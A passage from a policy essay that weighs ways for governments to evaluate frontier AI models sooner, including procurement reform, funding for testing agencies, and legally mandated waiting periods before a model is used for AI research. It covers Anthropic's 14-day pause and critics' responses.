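Governments could remove much of the lag after release without the developers' consent. If a ministry cut its approval time from six months to one, the factor would fall from 3.2 to 1.2. It could approve a supplier once and then clear each later model after a short standard test. A newer model may behave differently from earlier ones, so the test would have to cover the uses that could do the most harm. Work on classified networks would still take longer, because someone has to install the model there and secure it.

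More money would help agencies that already have access but cannot afford to use it fully. A legislature could set aside computing power for testing bodies, or raise their budgets as developers use more AI. It could also require developers to sell them access at cost. Free access would be cheaper still, but an agency that relied on a company's generosity would find it harder to criticise that company.

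For most regulators, purchasing reform looks like the best place to start. It saves five months in this example, more than any waiting period now under discussion, and imposes no new duties on companies. But it doesn't help with models that developers keep to themselves. Only early access or inside evaluators can address those.

### Waiting periods

Another approach is to make the developer wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws on risk assessment, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and the overall pace of development, along with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, which is about 0.5 to 0.8 of a doubling.

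The wait would narrow the head start only for research that improves AI, and only if governments used the time. Suppose a developer releases a model 120 days after training it and a ministry takes another 180 days to approve it. A 90-day wait would cut the developer's advantage in such research from 300 days to 210, and the factor from about 6.7 to 3.8. If officials had the model from the first day, they could use it for 90 days before the company did.

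Ninety days is long enough for some governance tasks. METR can usually measure a model's time horizon in one or two weeks, and a team with good tools could build and run many tests of a model's behaviour. Some human trials would also fit. But the wait would barely cover a 60-day public consultation, and the Department of Transportation needed 428 days for a fairly simple rule. A 90-day wait would therefore give testers time to find a danger, but any response would have to rely on existing powers.

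Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though staff can use it for safety and security work. Fourteen days is about an eighth of a doubling. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so the company could drop them.

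The exemption for safety work would be hard to police. Better tools for understanding a training run might make the next model both safer and more capable, so a company would be tempted to classify work on them as safety research. Checking the classification would require records of what staff used the model for. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check during the study, before METR had reached a conclusion. A legal waiting period would need inspectors who could insist on such checks.

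Some precautions can lengthen the head start. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. This protects the public from a model that criminals could exploit, but if staff keep using the model internally, outsiders fall further behind. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that delays a release could make up for the delay by giving evaluators access immediately.

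### The calls to pace development

Amodei is one of many people in the industry asking for a slower pace. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is less specific than Amodei's plan about how long to wait, but focuses more on making a slowdown possible across countries. A waiting period that only American companies observed would put them at a disadvantage.

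Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If a single 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with their previous model.

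Critics disagree about whether the plan asks too much or too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks developers should stop, likens Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He supposes six more generations of Claude could follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, which supports his complaint. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to 12 to 18 months, enough for a government to finish one ordinary rule. Häggström's criticism is therefore much stronger against Anthropic's current practice than against Amodei's proposal, although anyone who thinks the problem needs decades would find both inadequate.

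In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to who is proposing the slowdown. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it. A leader may gain from rules that hold everyone in place. The proposed law would spare small firms because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but a rival just behind Anthropic might still suspect that the wait protected Anthropic's position. Karpf's objection is a good reason for legislators to choose the length of the wait and for public inspectors to enforce it, but it does not show that waiting is a bad idea.

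The plan has little support in Washington so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes. That may improve the plan's chances, but a bill would still have to go through committees, votes and probably lawsuits. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a law on waiting periods took a year to pass, the time horizon would have grown about tenfold before the first company had to wait.
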